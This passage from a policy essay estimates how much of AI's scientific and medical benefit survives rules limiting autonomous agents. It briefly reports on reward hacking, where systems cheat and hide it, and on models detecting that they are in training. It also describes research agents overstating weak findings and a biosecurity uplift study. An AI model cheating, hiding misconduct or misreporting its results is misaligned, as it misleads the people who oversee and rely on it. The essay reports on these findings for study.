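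On this reading, the rule would sacrifice little of the ability that comes from checkable problems but more of the ability that comes from practice in live settings, such as recovering when a website changes halfway through a booking. Such practice matters more for carrying out work than for answering questions about it. This inference is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a trained Predictor, so the estimate also needs to allow for a general loss of ability. That loss can be expressed as a delay. If Predictors reached each level of ability a year later than agents would have, every benefit that depends on ability would arrive a year late, in addition to any time lost because people carry out the actions.

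### What LawZero has built so far

The design exists mainly on paper. When LawZero (2026) announced the technical paper in July 2026, it described the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions and said the team had proposed experiments to test them. LawZero also said that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". Accuracy here means closeness to the posterior, so a Predictor could be very accurate and still solve fewer hard problems than a model trained on rewards.

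The experiment that LawZero presents on its research page tested other developers' language models, with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), rather than a trained Predictor. The researchers disturbed each model's internal activity while it processed a particular sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models often answered with perfect accuracy. This result bears on the safety question of whether a model might be able to detect that it is in training.

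Larger tests need more computing power, and LawZero has been raising it. In late July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA had donated computing resources, and called them essential for training and evaluating the core components "at scale". The Canadian and German governments have since committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, the money will pay for more researchers and dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada.

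LawZero could still trail the largest companies for years simply because it has less money. That wouldn't count against the design in this estimate, since if a restriction applied to everyone, the companies that now train agents would put their own budgets into predictors.

In a November 2026 interview with CBS News, Bengio said that LawZero had shifted its research toward shorter-term goals because he now thinks things could go wrong sooner than he had expected. LawZero aims to show that AI can be trained in a way that doesn't "almost systematically lead to reward hacking", his term for systems that cheat and try to hide it. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published the same month, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that Scientist AI will first be used as a guardrail to block other systems' harmful actions. A Predictor could be a good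 guardrail and still be worse at science than the best models trained on rewards. A successful demonstration would therefore leave much of the question of whether it can be as capable unanswered, unless LawZero also tested the Predictor on hard scientific and mathematical problems.

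## Scientific discovery: separate the predictions from the extended work

Even a predictor as capable as an agent would supply only part of a discovery, because someone still has to ask the question and test the answer. The share of the scientific benefit that remains under a restriction on autonomous agents depends on which parts of the work are slow and whether AI has to do several of them in a row without human intervention.

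### Find the step that held up the work

A discovery usually involves five steps: choosing a question, forming a hypothesis, running an experiment, analyzing the results and checking the conclusion. Researchers often repeat steps, but the list is good enough for an estimate. For each discovery that involved AI, we can record who did each step, how long it took, and which step took longest before AI. We can then work out how many hours it would add if a person approved or carried out each of the AI's actions. If that adds an hour or two to a project of several months, the AI didn't need to work unsupervised.

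Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 100 days: 5 to choose the question, 20 to find a good hypothesis, 50 for the experiment, 15 for analysis and 10 for checking. A predictor that cuts the hypothesis step to 2 days saves 18 days. An agent that also cuts the analysis to 1 day saves 32. An answer-only rule would keep 18 of those 32 days, or 56 percent of the time saved. If the experiment took 60 days and the analysis only 5, the same AI would save 22 days as an agent, and the rule would keep 82 percent of that.

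### Protein shapes and crystals

AlphaFold is the best example for the claim that prediction is enough. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment could take a laboratory months or years. AlphaFold takes the sequence of the chain and returns a predicted shape, with an estimate of how reliable each part is. Researchers already had a clear question, and producing a hypothesis was the slow step, so a single prediction removed the delay. Google DeepMind and its partners have published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while laboratories have determined roughly 200,000 shapes by experiment. All three rules would allow AlphaFold.

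The effect on later research is harder to measure. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies science and innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. Some of that gap may exist because productive laboratories adopt new tools sooner. Even so, the predictions do not appear to have reduced users' experimental work. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and recommended treating the predictions as hypotheses. Many matched the data closely, but some were wrong even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. Laboratories therefore still do the experiments, and an agent that worked only at a computer wouldn't change that.

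The materials program GNoME sped up a step in materials discovery that wasn't the main obstacle. In 2023 Amil Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that it had found 2.2 million crystal structures, of which about 380,000 were the most stable and so the best candidates to make in a laboratory. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Their criticism is mostly about what GNoME predicted. It estimated whether a crystal would be stable, but someone who wants a better battery also needs to know whether the crystal conducts well and whether anyone can make it. An agent told to look for stable crystals would have produced much the same list. The search needed better predictions of useful properties and more laboratory work, and the answer-only rule would allow both.

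### Automated search against a scoring program

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works differently. A person supplies a mediocre first solution to a problem and a program that scores solutions. A language model proposes changes to the solution. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, then puts the best ones into the model's next prompts. Its best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, when the best earlier method needed 49. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about three-quarters of cases and beat it in about a fifth.

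With AlphaEvolve, people supply the question and the way to check answers, and software repeats the steps in between with nobody watching. The answer-only rule forbids this because AlphaEvolve is a scaffold that acts on a model's replies. A researcher could imitate it by copying each proposal into a test program herself. If the search needed 10,000 versions and each took her a minute, the work would take 167 hours, or about four working weeks. Under the step-approval rule it would take nearly as long, since she would have to approve every run. The bounded-delegation rule easily allows AlphaEvolve, because a person has fixed the goal, the program runs on a closed system, and the search ends when the budget runs out.

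She could keep some of the benefit under the answer-only rule by asking the model to write a search program that never calls the model. The program could try millions of variations overnight, but only on what its code already described, whereas AlphaEvolve's model can suggest a new approach in round 5,000.

### Proofs from a single prompt

The most striking recent results are in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, covering problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields. An unreleased model wrote them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so it produced results on roughly 9 percent of the problems.

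OpenAI's math results may not have required extended autonomous work, although the company describes the system as an agent. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which is publicly available. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line from the prompt that told the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open". Somebody stated a problem and received a proof some hours later. If the model only reasoned in between, the answer-only rule allows this, and typing in 4,000 prompts by hand at a minute each would take 67 hours.

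A smaller example from Meta fits the rule more clearly. Meta's model Muse Spark helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems, and the mathematicians used an ordinary chat window, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026).

A strict answer-only rule could still reduce the benefit, because running a program is an action, even on a computer with no outside connection. The rule could stop a model from running calculations while it reasons or testing its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical argument. Counting such isolated computation as part of composing an answer would keep nearly all of the benefit in mathematics. Otherwise, a mathematician would have to run each test and paste the result back.

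An experiment by Epoch AI shows how long these loops can be. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solutions he thought would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours. It could write and run code, start other agents and search an offline library of papers, but had no internet access. A separate program accepted only complete Lean proofs. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models resolved none.

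The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets. Its total rose to five resolved conjectures, at a cost of more than $220,000, and the successful runs lasted 5 to 84 hours. It made 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures without resolving any. These runs would satisfy the bounded-delegation rule, but the answer-only rule would bar them unless it exempted sealed calculation. The scores understate mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean.

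Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by October 29, many of them at once by OpenAI's October release. A newer model that mostly answered single prompts therefore appears to have done better than Astra did with days of tool use. The two differed in both budget and ability, so the comparison can't isolate the value of extended tool use. But it does suggest that in mathematics the quality of the model matters more than how long it can act alone.

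OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is better evidence for extended work. It took a large swarm of agents and reportedly cost millions of dollars. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17. Nobody could have approved each step at that pace. But people were also close to an answer, so part of the swarm's achievement was getting there sooner.

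### Checking and understanding the proofs

At first, OpenAI supplied machine-checked proofs for only 127 of the 372 solved problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). OpenAI later added more, and by late November about 42 percent of the main results had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

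thezvi argues that the checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and few have surfaced. Three withdrawals in 722 is indeed a low rate. But many of the papers run to more than 100 pages, and a few weeks is a short time to read them. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most to be correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the ones without a Lean proof. Even a Lean proof only establishes the exact statement that somebody wrote in Lean, and a person still has to judge whether it is the statement mathematicians cared about.

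Understanding a result takes longer than checking it. The Navier–Stokes proof is 166 pages long. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it. Another mathematician said he thinks it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". If an expert needed 40 hours to read each of the 722 manuscripts properly, reading them all would take one person about 29,000 hours, or 14 years of full-time work. The 40 hours is an invented figure, but it illustrates how the delay has moved to human reading. All three rules leave this reading to people but let them ask a model to explain a step.

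Researchers can also absorb a result quickly. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks, and that related techniques solved other important problems within days.

### An enzyme system and a robot laboratory

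In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found an unrecognized enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* in The Indian Express notes that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, which copies RNA into DNA. Claude appears to have been the first to recognize a row of repeated DNA sequences beside it and an extra protein of unknown function. The repeats interest biologists because CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool, has similar ones.

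Anthropic's scientists chose the goal of searching public databases for interesting enzymes of this type that nobody had studied closely. About 950 Claude agents then worked for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes. They narrowed 3,500 candidate systems to 20 and wrote a report on each, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports the company's estimate that an expert would have needed weeks or months for this work. Human scientists then built the system in a laboratory and confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the system's function is still unknown.

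The search was an AI chain, meaning consecutive steps done by AI with one human check at the end. Requiring human approval for every step would have made it impractical. If each agent took 100 actions, a biologist who spent 30 seconds on each of the 95,000 approvals would need about 790 hours, or 20 working weeks, which is probably as long as doing the search herself.

The answer-only rule would be less damaging. The biologist could run ordinary code that collects the DNA around each enzyme, sends the 3,500 candidates to the model one at a time, and saves the replies in a table. This would be a long list of questions rather than an agent, because no reply would affect what the code did next. But an agent that finds strange repeats can immediately check whether related viruses have them too, and she would have to do that herself for the most promising candidates. That might take her a week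 or two, so the rule would preserve much of the time saved, though the work would still take longer than Anthropic's 21 hours.

Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes how independent the finding was. He told the New York Times that his team had studied the system for four years and had not yet published. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports that the team had also used Anthropic's models regularly for three years and given them important findings about the enzyme. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published study describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' inputs, and that its biologists can't see those inputs.

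These statements don't settle where the idea came from, but the dispute reduces the benefit anyone can credit to the agents. If a team that used Claude as an assistant already had the finding, the 950 agents mainly brought its publication forward. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California also automated the experiments. Software proposed recipes for new inorganic compounds, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software interpreted the X-ray measurements and revised the recipes that failed. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the laboratory had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The robots had worked, but Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and found errors in the automated analysis. They concluded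 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds, whose atoms are arranged less regularly than in the predicted versions.

Approving each recipe would have taken little time at the A-Lab, which tested 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. At five minutes each, a chemist would spend under two hours a day on approvals, and she could approve a batch in the evening for the robots to run overnight. She might also have noticed the faulty analysis. The step-approval rule makes the enzyme search impractical but barely slows the A-Lab, because a software agent can act every few seconds, while a furnace takes hours to do one thing.

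### Handing over a whole research project

None of these cases tests whether an agent can take an open question, decide what would count as an answer, and carry the project through. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model's data has changed. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for its own computation, separate money for experiments, and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

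They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented computers that kept crashing. Kirgis et al. had surveyed colleagues beforehand, and most expected the agents to get stuck in unresolvable errors. The agents' first ideas also resembled the human researchers' own early approaches.

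The agents failed mostly on judgment. They tested ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were disappointing, and then presented weak negative findings as substantial. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their computing budget unused. They also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

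Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had their own approaches to the same questions. A second run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. Stronger models have appeared since, so this is evidence about agents in mid-2026, not about what they will be able to do in five years.

The result suggests that agents can already handle limited pieces of a project but not yet the whole project. Checking in for half an hour twice a day would have taken a supervisor six hours over the six days, and the supervisor could have redirected the agent to a better dataset on the first afternoon. Kirgis and colleagues didn't try this. If it worked, the bounded-delegation rule would lose none of the benefit here, because the supervisor would set each half-day task. The answer-only rule would lose the engineering,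 which took the agents days of continuous work and would take a person much longer.

### Whether agents would end the shortage of researchers

Aguirre replies that the world already has scientists and should give them better tools. An advocate of agents can answer that there aren't nearly enough scientists, that most interesting questions go unexamined because no one has time for them, and that a million artificial researchers would fix this.

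The arithmetic sometimes supports the advocate. Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time, with 600 spent on reading, coding and analysis and 400 on laboratory work, judgment and checking. If agents take over all 600 hours, the same researchers can finish 2.5 times as many projects. If an answer-only system halves the 600 hours, they can finish 1.43 times as many. Output rises by 150 percent with agents and 43 percent with the answer-only system, so the rule keeps only 29 percent of the gain. It kept much more in the 100-day project, where the experiment determined the pace.

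But delegated work also needs checking. If reviewing the agents' output took 200 more hours per project, each project would need 600 hours, the extra output would fall to 0.67, and the answer-only rule would keep 64 percent. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because an expert needs days to review each one. Proofs are the main exception, since Lean can confirm they are correct without using anybody's time. Experiments on language models have no equivalent check. The AI reviewers were right to reject both of the agents' papers, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they might have rejected a good one too.

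AI can also supply much of the extra labor by answering prompts. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems that AI solved first were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten, as we would expect if AI were relieving a shortage of mathematicians' time. OpenAI's 4,000 prompts suggest that single answers can now provide much of that relief. Agents add the most when the work consists of thousands of small actions on a computer and a person can judge the result quickly, as in the enzyme search. They would add far more if they could also run laboratories and learn to judge research. Amodei did not rule out Claude eventually operating laboratory equipment.

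### How much each rule would keep

The cases fall into three groups, which lose different amounts of the benefit. The table gives the rough share that each rule would keep in each group, compared with unrestricted agents of equal ability. It also gives each group's weight in the total, first if agents remain poor at research judgment and then if they become good at it. These figures are judgments based on the cases, and nobody has measured them.

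| Kind of discovery | Weight if judgment stays poor | Weight if judgment becomes good | Answer-only | Step-approval | Bounded-delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A prediction or proof that arrives as one answer | 60% | 40% | 80–95% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
| A search against a score or through a large archive | 35% | 30% | 20–50% | 30–60% | 90–100% |
| An open-ended project | 5% | 30% | 10–40% | 15–45% | 50–80% |

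Multiplying the weights by the shares and taking the lowest and highest totals gives the following ranges:

- The answer-only rule keeps about 40 to 75 percent of the scientific benefit.
- The step-approval rule keeps about 45 to 80 percent.
- The bounded-delegation rule keeps about 80 to 99 percent.

The step-approval figures are only slightly higher than the answer-only ones because approving an action on a computer often takes as long as carrying it out. Step approval does clearly better only when the actions are slow, as in the A-Lab.

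The claim that most scientific benefits survive is therefore safe under the bounded-delegation rule. Under the answer-only rule, it is likely true while agents remain poor at judgment, with 56 to 77 percent of the benefits surviving. If agents become good at running whole projects, that share falls to 41 to 65 percent, and the claim could easily be false.

A rule on training would lower all of these figures, because they assume equal ability. If the rule delayed predictors by a year, and the yearly benefit grew steadily from zero over the ten years counted, the restricted world would get 81 percent of the benefit it would get without the delay. The answer-only range would then be about 33 to 62 percent.

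## Medicine: find the steps that prediction shortens

A medical discovery helps patients only once doctors can act on it. TIME reports that Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, cites the prospect of curing disease as a reason to build AI that can do practically any human job. Whether cures need such a system depends on how much of getting a treatment to patients consists of working out answers, and how much is work that an agent could do faster than people.

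### From target to approved drug

Drug developers usually start with a target, a molecule in the body whose activity seems to contribute to a disease. They look for a compound that changes that activity and refine it into a candidate drug. Preclinical tests in cells and animals show whether the candidate seems safe enough to give to people. Phase 1 trials check safety and dose in a small group, phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in patients, and phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of people. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the evidence.

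*Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* estimates each stage for several types of product. These are its figures for the harder of its two classes of new chemical drugs:

| Stage | Length | Cost per candidate | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | 2.9 years | $10.0 million | 55% |
| Phase 1 | 1.9 years | $7.4 million | 57% |
| Phase 2 | 3.5 years | $6.4 million | 20% |
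| Phase 3 | 2.8 years | $36.1 million | 40% |

Discovery comes before all this. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives three to five years as the usual time from finding a target to naming a candidate, which brings the total to 14 to 16 years before the regulator's review. The review stops few drugs. In one set of industry estimates in *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*, 91 percent of submissions succeed, while 51 percent of projects survive discovery.

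Multiplying the success rates of the three trial phases gives a 4.6 percent chance that a candidate entering trials passes them all. Estimates for the whole industry are higher. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* describes an analysis of 7,455 drug programs that found a 9.6 percent chance of approval, with failures again most common in phase 2. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) gives a figure of 13.8 percent, based on records of more than 21,000 compounds. Commercial costs are also much higher than the table's figures. *A Guide to In Silico Drug Design* cites an estimate of $2.8 billion per new drug.

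### What speed and better odds are worth

Even if AI made discovery instantaneous, it would save only three to five years out of 14 to 16, or 21 to 31 percent of the time. Each drug would reach patients a few years sooner, but the same trial budget would produce the same number of drugs.

Higher success rates do increase the number of drugs a budget can produce. With the table's rates, getting one drug through phase 3 takes an average of 2.5 candidates in phase 3, 12.5 in phase 2 and about 22 in phase 1, and the trials cost about $330 million in all. If better prediction doubled the phase 3 success rate to 80 percent, developers would need half as many candidates in every phase, so the same budget would produce twice as many drugs. Doubling the phase 2 rate to 40 percent would produce only about 57 percent more, because each success would still require 2.5 expensive phase 3 trials.

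Bender and Cortés-Ciriano similarly found in *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (2021) that clinical success rates matter most, so making good decisions about which compound to take forward matters more than speed. Szalay, in a chapter for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project, though in the earliest steps running fewer experiments helps more.

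Most of this benefit needs only a predictor, which could help answer which protein to target, which molecule to make, whether it will damage the liver and which patients are likely to respond. An agent could also order compounds and schedule the tests, but as at the A-Lab, people can approve each batch in little time. An agent would help more with running the trials, which involve thousands of small administrative tasks.

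### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The most advanced example is zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis that BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes as designed with AI. Its owner, Takeda, ran two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. Patients randomly received zasocitinib, a placebo or an existing pill, apremilast, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. After 16 weeks, 71 and 69 percent of patients on zasocitinib in the two trials had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 and 13 percent on placebo and 32 and 30 percent on apremilast. In a later phase 3 trial, more than 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu, a rival pill.

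Takeda (2026) also reported more adverse events with zasocitinib than with placebo (62.1 percent of patients versus 46.9 percent), and more serious ones (3.0 percent versus under 1 percent). The FDA has accepted the application and should decide in the first quarter of 2027.

Sotyktu acts on the same protein, TYK2, so developers already had good reason to think that blocking it would help. AI contributed a better molecule for a known target. Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is a harder test because AI proposed both the molecule and its target, a protein called TNIK. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* puts the time from target to drug candidate at roughly 18 months, though *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development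 from Empirical Screening* warns that this figure comes from the industry.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters among the 18 on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 among the 17 on placebo. The 95 percent confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, running from 10.9 to 185.9 for the highest dose and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, seven patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three on placebo. These results justify a larger trial but don't establish that the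 drug works.

That trial began in September 2026. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that Insilico plans to enroll 320 patients at 47 centers in China and measure how fast their lung capacity declines over 52 weeks.

Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed AI-native companies and counted 21 successes among 24 drugs in phase 1 (88 percent) and 4 among 10 in phase 2 (40 percent), according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives historical rates of 40 to 65 percent for phase 1 and about 40 percent for phase 2. AI-designed drugs therefore seem to do better in phase 1 and no better in phase 2, but with only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent.

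*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* suggests that AI-designed molecules do well in phase 1 because that phase mostly tests whether a molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, which AI doesn't yet predict much better than people do. Bender and colleagues give AI less credit for the phase 1 result. They point out that most AI programs work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

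If the phase 1 improvement is real, raising that rate in the table from 57 to 87 percent would produce about a fifth more drugs from the same trial budget. The larger gains depend on predicting which targets matter in people, and it is unclear whether that requires agents. Better predictions might come from more human data, which hospitals and laboratories could collect under any of the three rules. But if agents learned to run whole research programs well, they might work out the biology sooner, and the answer-only rule would then mean losing part of the most valuable gain in medicine.

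### Screening: AI sorts, radiologists decide

Prediction can reach patients much faster in diagnosis, because there is no drug to develop. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The software marked suspicious areas and scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

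The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next scheduled screening. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the researchers could conclude that AI screening was not meaningfully worse, but not that it reduced these cancers. The improvement in detection was clearer, with AI screening catching 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without AI. Screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* adds that radiologists had 44 percent less reading to do with AI.

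At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the AI did not recall anyone for further tests by itself. All three rules would therefore allow nearly everything in the trial. A strict answer-only rule might require a clerk to send each mammogram to the right reading list, but the clerk could process a whole day's scores at once.

Reading mammograms from 53,000 women twice takes about 106,000 readings, and AI cut that to about 59,000. A system that read mammograms alone could in principle remove the rest, so the supervised version captures 44 percent of the possible saving in radiologists' labor. The trial didn't test whether unsupervised AI would be as safe. Better detection matters more to the women than this saving, and the supervised version already provides it. Radiologists did worse with CheXpert even though it was accurate, but this trial shows that such a result isn't inevitable.

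### Novices in a laboratory

Good answers may be much less useful to someone who can't carry them out. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study of whether AI could help novices acquire dangerous skills. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025.

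Four of the 77 participants with language models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). Experts had predicted 27 percent and skilled forecasters 12 percent. The models seemed to help more with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They helped least with assembling DNA, where they frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn a technique better by watching it than by reading about it.

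The trial had only nine completions, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Pooling all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models are more than a year old, and the participants were mostly undergraduates, who are much less able than a trained chemist to notice a wrong reagent.

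Like the CheXpert study, the trial suggests that test scores can overstate R, here because the users lacked practical skill. It provides little evidence about A − R, because no group had an agent. An agent confined to a computer could not have done the manual work either, although it might have caught some of the wrong sequences by checking them with other software. Only an agent that controlled laboratory robots could have done that work, and such an agent could also help an expert. Until robotic laboratories are common, the shortage of people with laboratory skills reduces the benefits of both agents and predictors.

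### Recruitment, records and follow-up care

The case for using agents to run trials is stronger than the length of treatment suggests. Zuojun Xu, who leads the rentosertib phase 3 trial, told Insilico Medicine (2026) that getting from the start of phase 3 to final approval would take three to four years under favorable conditions. Each patient takes the drug for one year. The other two to three years go to recruiting patients, who join at different times, and to collecting and analyzing the data and waiting for the regulator. *Revolutionizing clinical trials* lists under-enrollment and patients dropping out among the causes of trial failure. But more trials fail because the drug doesn't work. *Can adaptive clinical trials help to solve the productivity crisis* cites a review of 640 new treatments in which 54 percent failed, 57 percent of those because they weren't effective enough.

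A predictor can do part of the recruiting. Ordinary code could run it on each of a hospital's 20,000 patient records, and it might find 200 people who appear to qualify. A nurse would still have to call them. An agent could contact them, answer routine questions, book the first visit, send reminders and chase missing test results. Suppose the predictor saved six months per phase and the agent saved a year. Over three phases, the answer-only rule would then add a year and a half, or about 10 percent of the whole path from target to drug, and the delay would hurt people who are already ill.

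The same pattern appears in ordinary care, where patients often know what they should do but nobody follows up. Suppose a clinic has 5,000 patients with long-term illnesses and contacts each of them four times a year to renew prescriptions, arrange tests or rebook missed visits. At ten minutes each, these 20,000 contacts take about 3,300 hours. If a predictor chose whom to contact and drafted the messages, staff might need only five minutes per contact, halving the time. With step approval, an AI would write and send the messages, and a nurse would spend 30 seconds approving each one. If a contact took four messages, she would spend two minutes on it, and the clinic would save 80 percent of the original time. Under the bounded-delegation rule, she could give the AI a list of 200 people to rebook and look only at the cases it couldn't resolve.

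Step approval does much better than the answer-only rule here because approving a message is faster than sending one and dealing with the reply. In record-keeping, the answer-only rule keeps most of the time saved on visit summaries, since a predictor can draft them for the doctor to sign, but somebody still has to enter the orders and send the referrals.

These figures are invented, and there is much less evidence for agents in this kind of work than for AI in breast screening. Still, the potential gain is large because so much medical work consists of small tasks like these.

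### The share that each rule keeps

The ranges below are judgments made on the same basis as those for scientific discovery. The low figures for new drugs allow for the possibility that agents become good at research and learn the biology faster. The two rows of totals differ in how much the health gains depend on administration.

| Source of benefit | Answer-only | Step-approval | Bounded-delegation |
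|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 65–95% | 70–95% | 85–100% |
| Diagnosis and screening | 75–95% | 80–95% | 95–100% |
| Running trials, records and follow-up care | 30–55% | 60–85% | 80–95% |
| Total, weighted 50/25/25 | 59–85% | 70–93% | 86–99% |
| Total, weighted 30/20/50 | 50–75% | 67–90% | 85–98% |

The answer-only rule therefore keeps roughly 50 to 85 percent of the medical benefit, the step-approval rule 67 to 93 percent, and the bounded-delegation rule 85 to 99 percent. In nearly all of these cases, people can have most of AI's medical benefits without agents. This conclusion comes closest to failing under the answer-only rule, if follow-up care matters more than new drugs and agents are very good at providing it.

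## Forecasting: work out what a forecast is worth without automated action

Forecasting should be the easiest benefit for a predictor to deliver, because a forecast is an answer. But a forecast is valuable only if somebody acts differently because of it, so an estimate of its value has to account for the action too.

### When a warning is worth acting on

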